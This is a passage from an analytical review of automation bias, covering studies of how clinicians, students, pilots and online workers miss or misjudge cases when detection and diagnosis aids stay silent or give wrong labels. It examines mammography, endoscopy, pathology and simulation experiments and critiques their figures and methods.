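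Regular use of AI may also weaken endoscopists' unaided skill. heise online describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists whose detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after three months of regular AI use. The study compared rates before and after, so something else that changed in those months may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, a clinic that compared aided and unaided examinations after a year of AI use would overestimate AI's benefit, because its endoscopists' unaided detection rate would have fallen.

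The value of the extra findings depends more on their size, and most of the additional polyps are small. In a trial by Carolina Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues, 3,213 people had a colonoscopy after a positive stool test. Endoscopists found advanced growths in 34.8% of those examined with the aid and 34.6% of the others. The trainees in Altal and colleagues' analysis found no more advanced adenomas with the aid than without it. Across a larger set of trials, detection of advanced growths rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. Large polyps are easier to see, so fewer may be left for an aid to reveal. They are also rarer, which makes an improvement harder to detect.

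The EAGLE trial is the main exception. Kader and colleagues tested software whose developers had deliberately included many large polyps and sessile serrated lesions in the training data. Among 841 patients, endoscopists found 0.12 large polyps per colonoscopy with the software and 0.05 without it. For sessile serrated lesions, the figures were 0.08 and 0.03. Earlier systems' weakness with important polyps may therefore come partly from their training. However, the counts are small, with 34 serrated lesions found with the software and 11 without it, and the researchers excluded 132 of the 973 patients after randomisation.

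EAGLE also shows that finding more polyps leaves more to name. About 54% of the polyps that endoscopists removed were clinically relevant in both groups, which the researchers describe as no increase in unnecessary removals. But endoscopists using the aid removed more polyps altogether, and by the trial's counts, removals that turned out not to be relevant rose from 0.57 to 0.77 per patient. A reliable classification aid would therefore be most useful in a clinic that already had a detection aid.

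The claim that AI helps less with naming rests on much weaker comparisons. Detection trials have randomly assigned tens of thousands of patients, though the endoscopists always knew whether they had the aid. In the Montreal study, endoscopists used the classification aid if the room had it and they wanted it. Equal accuracy in the two groups would hide a benefit if endoscopists turned the aid on for polyps they found difficult, and could hide harm if the most confident endoscopists used it most. The classification studies that Downes and colleagues reviewed were also small, with between 61 and 630 polyps each. Many of them excluded diagnoses that endoscopists made with low confidence, which a second opinion seems most likely to change. So researchers have good evidence that detection aids help endoscopists find more small adenomas, but they haven't yet tested classification aids well enough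 to rule out a similar benefit. The mammography experiment with scores on request is a reason to expect a benefit when a person has noticed something but is unsure what it is.

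## What happens when the aid is silent about something real?

A trial that compares aided with unaided examinations measures the aid's average effect. That average can hide a loss, because people using the aid may find more of the targets it marks but fewer of the ones it misses than they would have found unaided. To measure that loss, researchers have to separately analyze the targets that the aid missed, which they first did in simulated cockpits.

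### Unannounced events in a simulated cockpit

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the term "automation bias" to a study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which pilots in a simulated flight made both omission and commission errors. The group then studied students doing a simpler task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates that tested whether people miss more with an imperfect aid than with no aid.

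The students used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a drifting circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a coloured marker on a map, and another whenever the pointer on one of four gauges entered a red zone. After ten seconds in the red, the pointer went back to normal and they could no longer respond. There were 100 such events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each.

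Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had warned these students that the aid might make both kinds of error and told them the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Both groups had the same gauges in front of them, so the extra misses almost certainly came from having the aid. (The report's discussion says that aided students got 65% of these events right, which does not match 2.44 misses out of six. The 2.44 is more likely to be correct, because the report's totals add up only with that figure.)

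The next table breaks down those totals. The numbers for the last six events follow from the error counts and the overall scores.

| Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 that it did not announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The aid prevented about eleven errors and caused about six, roughly two omissions and four commission errors. It made the students more reliable on average, but the total doesn't show that they were also more than ten times as likely to miss an event the aid failed to announce.

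The students missed these events even though they underestimated the aid. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They believed it missed about three times as many events as it did, but still did not watch the gauges closely enough to catch those events. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map missed more, and those who thought it failed more often made fewer errors. The aid did not seem to free much attention for other work, since students who had it tracked the circle no better and found the session just as hard.

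In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, all with an aid that failed to announce six events. They missed 1.85 of the six on average. Working with a co-pilot made no significant difference, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they could not give the gauges their full attention. Neither training about automation errors nor adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions reduced omissions. The word appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so it could not remind anyone to check when the aid gave none.

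### Missing alerts in electronic prescribing

Anyone who looked at a gauge with its pointer in the red zone would have known that something was wrong, so nearly all of the cockpit omissions must have been missed cues. Prescribing medicines takes more judgement than reading a gauge. Hospital software can warn doctors about prescribing errors, such as combining two drugs that interact dangerously, but commercial systems often fail to flag significant interactions.

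Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for invented patients on a simulated system. Its alerts were sometimes correct, sometimes incorrect and sometimes switched off. Compared with no alerts, incorrect alerts increased omission errors by 33.3%, 24.5% and 26.7% in three sets of scenarios. The students also made many commission errors by accepting false alerts. Neither task complexity nor interruptions changed the effect, which is some evidence that the effect does not depend on overload.

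The error counts don't distinguish students who never checked whether two drugs interact from those who wondered about it and took the missing alert as a sign that the combination was safe. A record of which drug references each student opened would help separate the two groups.

### Three ways from a missing prompt to a miss

Alberdi and colleagues identify three ways an aid that gives no prompt can lead its user to miss something, though they say there may be others. They draw mainly on breast screening.

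One reason readers miss a cancer that the aid hasn't marked is reduced search, meaning they stop before examining everything. Readers who have learned that an unmarked area rarely contains cancer may skim it and not see the tumour, which is a missed cue.

Readers may also use the software's prompts as diagnostic evidence, which the designers did not intend. The software's instructions told readers who had already decided to recall a patient not to change their minds because there was no prompt. A reader who cancels the recall for that reason has seen the tumour but misclassified it.

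The last route is a raised threshold for recall. A reader working alone might recall a woman with a borderline shadow to be safe. With software available, the same reader may wait for the prompts before deciding, and not recall her if the shadow is unmarked. This is also a misclassification, but it's harder to detect than a cancelled recall because the reader hadn't yet decided to recall her when the prompts appeared. The reader may not realize they have become stricter.

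An aid's silence about something real can lead a person to overlook it (an omission error) or to see it but misjudge it (a misclassification error). An aid designed to prevent omission errors can therefore cause misclassification errors.

A raised threshold can also be a sensible response to a good aid. In an invented example, a reader finds 1,000 borderline spots over several years, of which 100 are cancers. The software marks 80 of the cancers and 180 of the 900 harmless spots. Of the 740 unmarked spots, 20 are cancers, so a missing mark lowers the chance of cancer from 10% to under 3%. A reader who dismissed every unmarked spot would spare 720 women unnecessary tests and miss 20 cancers. Screening programmes can recall only a limited number of women, so an aid that prompts more recalls gives readers a reason to be stricter about unmarked spots. Alberdi and colleagues point out that readers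 may overcompensate, and that even if they don't, they will miss some cancers they would have caught without the aid, though they will miss fewer overall.

Alberdi and colleagues object to "complacency" as the usual explanation for omission errors because the word implies that the person was careless, when the aid may be the cause. A radiologist who has to work out why the software marked each of a dozen harmless spots has less time to search the rest of the image, and this can happen even to someone who distrusts the software. Alberdi and colleagues found signs of automation bias among mammogram readers who said they did not trust the software. They also cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that operators often know that an aid is unreliable and depend on it anyway to save attention for other tasks.

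The cockpit results partly support explanations other than complacency. Students who thought the aid missed nearly a fifth of all events did not expect it to catch everything. But missing events was linked to feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility, which is close to what most people mean by complacency, so complacency can't be ruled out. The explanation matters in practice because telling people to be more vigilant does not free up the time they spend on false marks.

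### Good readers and hard cancers

The best-known evidence that prompts can harm skilled readers comes from *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013). They reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals, 30 of them radiologists, each read 180 mammograms twice, once with prompts and once without, in random order. Sixty of the women had cancer. The original researchers had found that prompts had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity, but Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that gains and losses had cancelled out.

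They measured the difficulty of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without prompts. They measured each reader's ability, also without prompts, as:

ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This score is 0 for a reader who recalls women at random and 1 for a reader who is always right. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then used regression to estimate how prompts changed the chance of recall for each combination of reader and cancer.

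Prompts raised the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% CI 0.3 to 2.8), but lowered the six best readers' sensitivity on the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (95% CI 3.4 to 25.7).

The loss is nine times as large as the gain in percentage points, but it applies to far fewer decisions. Six readers each read 15 cancers, for a total of 90 readings, so a loss of 14.5 points means about 13 fewer correct recalls. The gain applies to 1,980 readings and means about 32 more, so the result is compatible with a small overall benefit.

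The loss may also be smaller than it looks. Povyakalo and colleagues drew the boundaries between good and weaker readers, and between hard and easy cancers, after seeing where the effect of the prompts changed direction, which tends to exaggerate differences. They also picked the six best readers by their unaided scores. Some of those readers probably had a lucky session and would have done worse in another, even without prompts. Without prompts, the six recalled 40% of the hard cancers and the other readers 29%. If that gap was entirely luck, it would account for about 11 points of the 14.5-point loss. Povyakalo and colleagues think luck had little influence, because ability scores were not significantly correlated with sensitivity. But the correlation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), and a weak correlation does not show that the six were truly better at hard cancers.

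It is also uncertain whether missing prompts caused the loss. The software correctly marked only four of the 15 hard cancers, so most of the readings in question involved a cancer that it had missed. However, when the researchers analysed the correctly marked cancers separately from the rest, they found no significant effect on the best readers for either set of cancers. Two further experiments by the same team provide stronger evidence that missing prompts can cause such a loss. They deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark, and readers were significantly less sensitive with the software than without it.

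The most useful finding may be that people and software had trouble with the same cancers. The software marked 82% of the easier ones, close to the 80% in the invented example above, but only 27% of the hard ones. If it marked 27% of the cancers in that example, 73 of the 100 would go unmarked, and an unmarked spot would have a 9% chance of being cancer, compared with 10% before the software was used. A missing mark is good evidence that an ordinary spot is harmless, but almost no evidence that a subtle one is. Readers who learn from ordinary cases how much to rely on the software will rely on it too much in the cases where they are least sure themselves.

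### Ten readers and a modern AI system

The software in those experiments predates deep learning. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested Lunit, a current commercial system, with ten readers from the British breast screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The AI gave each suspicious region a score out of 100 and displayed a prompt if the score was 10 or more.

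The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It failed to mark the cancer in 14 cases and marked a false finding in another 14. It was right about the remaining 32, which were 26 cancers and six healthy women.

For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers caught) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. For the 14 healthy women with false AI marks, median specificity rose from 21% (three women correctly cleared) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

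The rise in specificity is odd, because a false mark should make a reader more likely to recall a healthy woman. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who credited experienced readers with good judgement about false prompts. That is generous, since they still recalled about 60% of these healthy women. The scores may explain the rise better. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows the images of a healthy woman whom six of the ten readers would have recalled without AI. The AI marked three regions with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and only two readers then recalled her. The marks were technically false alarms, but a score of 35 out of 100 may have reassured a reader who was already worried about a spot.

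If readers treated low scores as evidence that a spot was harmless, they may have treated missing scores the same way and dismissed some cancers after seeing them, which would be a failure of judgement. Taib and colleagues instead favour a failure of attention. In the passage Hall quotes, they attribute the missed cancers to readers searching less and pausing less often when the AI had not marked the right area.

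### Did the readers stop looking?

The eye-tracking evidence for that explanation is thin. When the AI missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. In another group of cases, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it.

Sources disagree about which cases had the shorter fixations. AuntMinnie reports that they were on the cancers that the AI missed. Taib and colleagues say they were on the cases of healthy women with false marks, and Hall quotes the researchers describing a quicker, more superficial review of false prompts. The researchers' own account is more reliable. The mistake makes the evidence look tidier than it is. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that readers looked less often and for less time at the cases with cancer, and that the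 eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism". If the shorter fixations were on the healthy women's cases, they accompanied better decisions, so a small reduction in looking can't by itself be a sign of harm.

The change was also small, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second, or from about 14 fixations to about 13 over a 30-second reading. In the formula from the first section, a reader's sensitivity is *a* × *c*, the chance of noticing a cancer times the chance of labelling it correctly. If 6% fewer fixations meant a 6% lower chance of noticing, sensitivity would fall from 71% to about 67%. For attention alone to lower it to 39%, the chance of noticing would have to fall by 45%.

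One missing fixation could still be decisive if it would have landed on the tumour, and an average over the whole image can't show that. Researchers would have to check whether each reader's gaze reached the cancers that the reader caught alone but missed with AI. If it didn't reach them, Taib and colleagues are right about reduced search. If readers looked straight at the tumours for a second or more and then cleared the women, the AI's silence mainly affected their judgement.

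### The order of the readings and the choice of cases

Every reader worked without AI first and with AI second, so any other change between the rounds would look like an effect of AI. Remembering the cases would probably have helped readers the second time, which would make the real loss larger than the measured one. Readers may also have become less willing to recall women for further tests in the second round. About two-thirds of the women in the set had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and readers who realised this may have adjusted.

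The two main results are consistent with a general reluctance to recall. With AI, the typical reader recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the AI had missed (a fall of 32 percentage points) and fewer of the healthy women it had wrongly marked (a fall of 18 points). If the 18-point fall measures how much more reluctant readers had become, that reluctance could explain over half of the 32-point fall. This estimate is rough because the two groups of women had different images and the scores may have reassured readers in both groups.

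*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a similar pattern in 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. After two readers had assessed each examination and settled any disagreement, sensitivity was 81% without AI and 75% with it, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With AI, the readers missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. In ordinary screening, the same examinations had produced a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. The readers were evidently much more willing to recall women in the experiment than in ordinary screening, and the AI, which the researchers had calibrated for ordinary screening, partly reversed that change. So a drop in sensitivity with AI does not necessarily mean that readers have become careless.

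A second unaided round, or a random order like that in the experiment Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed, would have separated the effect of AI from the effect of rereading the cases. Until someone repeats the test that way, the 32 points are best treated as a rough estimate from a pilot study. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that earlier search experiments also found that correct cues helped and incorrect ones hurt performance.

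The choice of cases also affects the result. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy women, so it was wrong about nearly half of the cases. Readers in a clinic would see far fewer errors and might rely on the AI more, which could make each miss more damaging. However, the readers in the study had little experience with AI, and regular users may learn where it tends to fail. Most of the cases also had at least one prompt, so when the AI missed a cancer, it may have placed a prompt elsewhere in the breast. Readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases with no prompts and 34 seconds over those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie. Readers may therefore have missed some cancers because prompts drew them to the wrong place, rather than because the lack of prompts reassured them.

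### Looking at less of the breast without a measured loss

A larger eye-tracking experiment found that radiologists searched less and performed better with AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues asked 12 Dutch radiologists to read 150 examinations with and without AI. Half of the women examined had cancer.

| | Without AI | With AI |
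|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast that readers looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time before first looking at it | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |

Only the first two of the five changes were statistically significant. Overall accuracy improved significantly from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rates of search, recognition and decision errors did not change significantly.

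The area that readers looked at shrank by 14%, a larger relative change than the 6% drop in fixations that Taib and colleagues measured. The measures are different, but the comparison makes it harder to argue that a slightly narrower search must cause readers to miss many cancers. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggested that low AI scores had reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. She also warned that relying on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers.

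AI can broaden the search rather than narrow it. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a small study of chest X-rays, radiologists found abnormalities sooner when the software showed boxes from the start, but they took longer overall and looked at more of the lungs.

The Dutch result is compatible with the British one because it covers all the cancers together. The Dutch experiment's AI was very accurate. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe observed that it did better alone than the radiologists did with its help, and that they could have trusted it more. If an AI misses few cancers, a narrower search does little harm on average, even if radiologists then overlook most of the cancers the AI misses.

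How often the aid is silent about something real therefore determines whether its help outweighs the harm. Let *m* be the share of real targets that the aid misses, *G* the improvement in people's sensitivity on the targets it marks, and *L* the drop on those it misses. Then:

change in sensitivity = (1 − m) × G − m × L

The aid's gains and losses cancel out when *m* equals G / (G + L). In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to announced events 13 percentage points more often than students without it, and missed unannounced events 38 points more often. At those rates, the gains and losses would cancel out if the aid left about a quarter of events unannounced. If AI raised sensitivity by 5 points on the cancers it marked and lowered it by 32 points on the others, they would cancel out if it missed about one cancer in seven.

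These break-even points assume that *L* stays the same as *m* changes, which is doubtful. The less often an aid misses something, the less reason people have to check, so its rare misses may become harder to catch. The formula also treats all patients alike. Alberdi and colleagues warn that an aid can lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a particular age or ethnic group, if it tends to miss their cancers.

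## What happens when the aid gives the wrong label?

If the aid gives a wrong label instead of staying silent, the person no longer has to notice the problem alone, but must find evidence against the answer they were given and then believe that evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested how often people manage this, using a simulated life-support system for a space capsule.

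In the first experiment, 56 engineering students had to diagnose faults in the capsule's oxygen and nitrogen supply and order the right repair. The screen hid each reading until a student clicked on it, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened. Fourteen students worked alone. The other 42 had an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis.

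Eighteen of the 42 students who got the wrong diagnosis from the aid accepted it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Across all 19 faults, the aid still reduced errors. Students with the aid made about 0.4 wrong diagnoses each, and students without it made about 1.7.

### Three routes from a wrong label to a wrong decision

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had first opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and the other 7 had skipped some. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who accepted the diagnosis did not slow down, which suggests that they noticed nothing odd.

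To find out what information such students had taken in, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis.

| Route | What the student did | Kind of failure | Students |
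|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete cross-checking | Did not open all the readings needed to test the diagnosis | Missed cue | 6 |
| Looking without taking in | Opened the contrary readings but could not report them correctly | Missed cue | 4 |
| Discounting | Could report the contrary readings but followed the aid anyway | Misclassification | 1 |

By this count, ten of the eleven commission errors were missed cues. A wrong label can therefore cause people to miss cues, a failure usually associated with an aid that gives no alert. Three of the four students who looked at the readings without taking them in remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. A cut-off for gaze time might have classified these students' errors as decision errors, because each reading stayed on the screen for ten seconds, giving them plenty of time to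 look at it.

The questionnaire tested memory, though, and a student who saw the low reading and dismissed it might have remembered it as normal a moment later. Only four of the 77 students who caught the mistake had trouble recalling what they had checked, so the readings weren't generally hard to remember. But students probably remember a reading better when it exposes a mistake than when it seems to change nothing.

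Eleven errors are also too few to show how common each route is, and the proportions probably depend on the task. The readings in the simulation plainly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and the students had trained for hours to interpret them. A shadow on a mammogram is more ambiguous, and a radiologist can see it clearly, weigh it against the aid's label and still reach the wrong conclusion. Discounting may therefore be much more common in medical imaging than in the simulation.

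### How often people accept wrong labels

Acceptance rates vary widely even within one laboratory. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier studies with a similar life-support task, in which 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. In Skitka's first cockpit experiment, the error rate on events with a wrong instruction was about 65%.

Whether people have seen the aid fail explains some of this variation. In the second life-support experiment, half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of those 44 accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses.

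The kind of advice may matter too. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on either the wings or the tail. Pilots made better decisions when an aid identified the type of icing correctly, but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the advice didn't fit. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do. In the life-support simulation, however, students accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often whether the aid only named the fault, also listed what to do, or offered to do it for them.

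*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which incorrect decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. The meta-analysis covered tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and prescribing drugs, and researchers often quote its figure for medicine. If this is a relative increase, a doctor who would get 20% of cases wrong alone would get about 25% wrong with incorrect advice.

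A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a far larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists in the experiment rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

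| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. By these figures, wrong suggestions tripled or quadrupled the error rate, whereas the meta-analysis found a rise of about a quarter. Part of the gap arises because Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, so the drop in accuracy includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and the loss of help from correct ones. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made the radiologists trust the aid more than they would trust a product they had seen fail. The study also counted any rating in the wrong category as an error,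 even though some neighbouring categories on the scale lead to the same treatment.

Evidence from real aids used in patient care is rarer. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. The figures don't show how many of these electrocardiograms the clinicians would have misread without the computer's label.

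### Experts who answered before seeing the label

Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system in a recent experiment with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue on their own, then estimated it again two weeks later with the AI's prediction on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

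In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert who had been right without the AI moved with it to the wrong side of the threshold. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong moved to the right side. The AI did slightly more harm than good by this measure, yet the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with AI. Both results can hold because a label changes only when an estimate crosses 25%, so a small shift near the threshold can change the label even though a large improvement far from it does not.

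Rosbach and colleagues describe the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. This rate is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong. The chance that an expert gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong must have been higher. But experts might have changed some of the 38 answers even without AI, because estimates of tumour cells are known to vary widely and nobody repeated the task unaided.

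Experts gave up correct answers equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in each condition. Their wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, chance could easily explain the difference. There is better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. In a regression, the weight of the AI's prediction in the final estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

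The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people spot a wrong label. The pathologists could see which cells the AI had counted as tumour, and still moved towards its mistakes. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), participants recruited online followed a drone mission with explanations of what the drones were doing. They understood 62.5% of the situation correctly when a drone had made the right decision and 23% when it had made a wrong one. Five domain experts also believed a drone that had wrongly detected a person. The researchers concluded that explanations made automation bias worse, but comparing right and wrong decisions doesn't show how people would have done without explanations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies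 of AI assistance and found that they disagreed about whether people over-rely on AI recommendations, even when experts received a single suggestion.

### When the aid repeats the person's own mistake

Counting the correct answers that people gave up leaves out a common case, where the person was already wrong and the aid agreed. The aid didn't cause the error, but it may have removed the last chance of correcting it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) calls this false confirmation, a term from a study of doctors who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of those doctors changed a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors in that study.

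Their own analysis appears to use the same 28 pathology experts. When the AI's wrong prediction was close to an expert's wrong estimate, the prediction had a weight of 0.60 in the expert's final answer, and the earlier estimate had a weight of 0.25. When the two were more than 15 percentage points apart, the weights were about equal, at 0.43 for the prediction and 0.47 for the estimate. Experts rated their confidence at 3.9 out of 5 when the AI agreed with them, compared with 3.2 when it did not.

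The regression weights are less convincing than they look. If an expert estimates 40% and the AI predicts 42%, a final answer of 41% could have followed either, so the regression has little information to separate their influence. The researchers also selected the two sets of cases differently. The first set included only cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's prediction and the final answer all erred in the same direction, while the second had no such restriction. The rise in confidence doesn't depend on the regression, and it is more worrying because a confident pathologist is less likely to ask a colleague.

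A person can reasonably trust an aid that agrees with them, because two independent opinions that match are more likely to be right than either alone. But when the same cases are difficult for both, as they were for the mammogram readers and the older software, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Under time pressure, experts relied on the AI more in general, but the link between agreeing with a prediction and accepting it weakened slightly, from 0.65 to 0.56. The researchers had expected hurried experts to fall back on their own beliefs and favour the AI more when it agreed with them. Hurried experts may instead have become less selective about which predictions they accepted. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not report a direct test of whether the two links differed.

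### When rejecting a label takes effort

People may also accept a wrong label because correcting it is a nuisance. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. In fact, the researchers had written the figures. Each worker saw ten tables. The results cover the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Half of the workers only had to say whether the figure was right. The others also had to type in the correct value if they rejected the figure.

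Workers who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as an example of automation bias, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). The extra effort seems to have raised their threshold for disagreeing with the AI, which increased one kind of error and reduced the other. In a hospital, where a missed cancer can be far more harmful than an unnecessary second look, the same shift could seriously hurt patients without changing overall accuracy.

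Whether workers caught a mistake depended much more on the kind of mistake than on the effort. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of the mistakes they had to apply the rules in the instructions to recognise. A worker who overlooks a wrong digit has probably missed a cue, while one who reads the right cell but misapplies the rule has misclassified it. However, the experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so the low figure may reflect how hard the rules were rather than deference to the AI.

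Workers who had expressed more doubt about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, which seems to contradict the benefit of early failures in the life-support simulation. However, the students in that simulation found out that the aid had been wrong, while the online workers may have accepted some of the early mistakes without learning that they were mistakes.

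### Rejecting correct labels

On one table in the study by Beck and colleagues, most workers made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct suggestion. Only 21% accepted the suggested figure. Recognising that it was correct required knowledge of two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity. Endoscopists likewise misclassified some polyps by overruling the software's correct labels.

Rejecting a correct label can have consequences as serious as accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

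Kahn and colleagues measured both mistakes in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main analysis covers trials with the easier aircraft and AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

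| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer, as a share of all these trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason. Skill at the task could also explain the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but experience with AI could also have contributed, because they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far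 more people had used AI.

The second row doesn't strongly support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people reject correct advice much more often than they accept wrong advice, though it appears to. The AI was right in roughly half of the cadets' 516 trials, or about 258, and cadets kept their original answer in 229 of these. If they were as accurate as during practice, they had already given the right answer in about 200 of the 258 and had no reason to switch. Most of these apparent rejections were probably cases of agreement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

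People can lose trust in an aid and still accept its correct labels. In the life-support simulation, students who saw the aid fail early trusted it much less, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept using its diagnoses but checked them more thoroughly, opening 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure.

### Experiments that cannot detect omission errors

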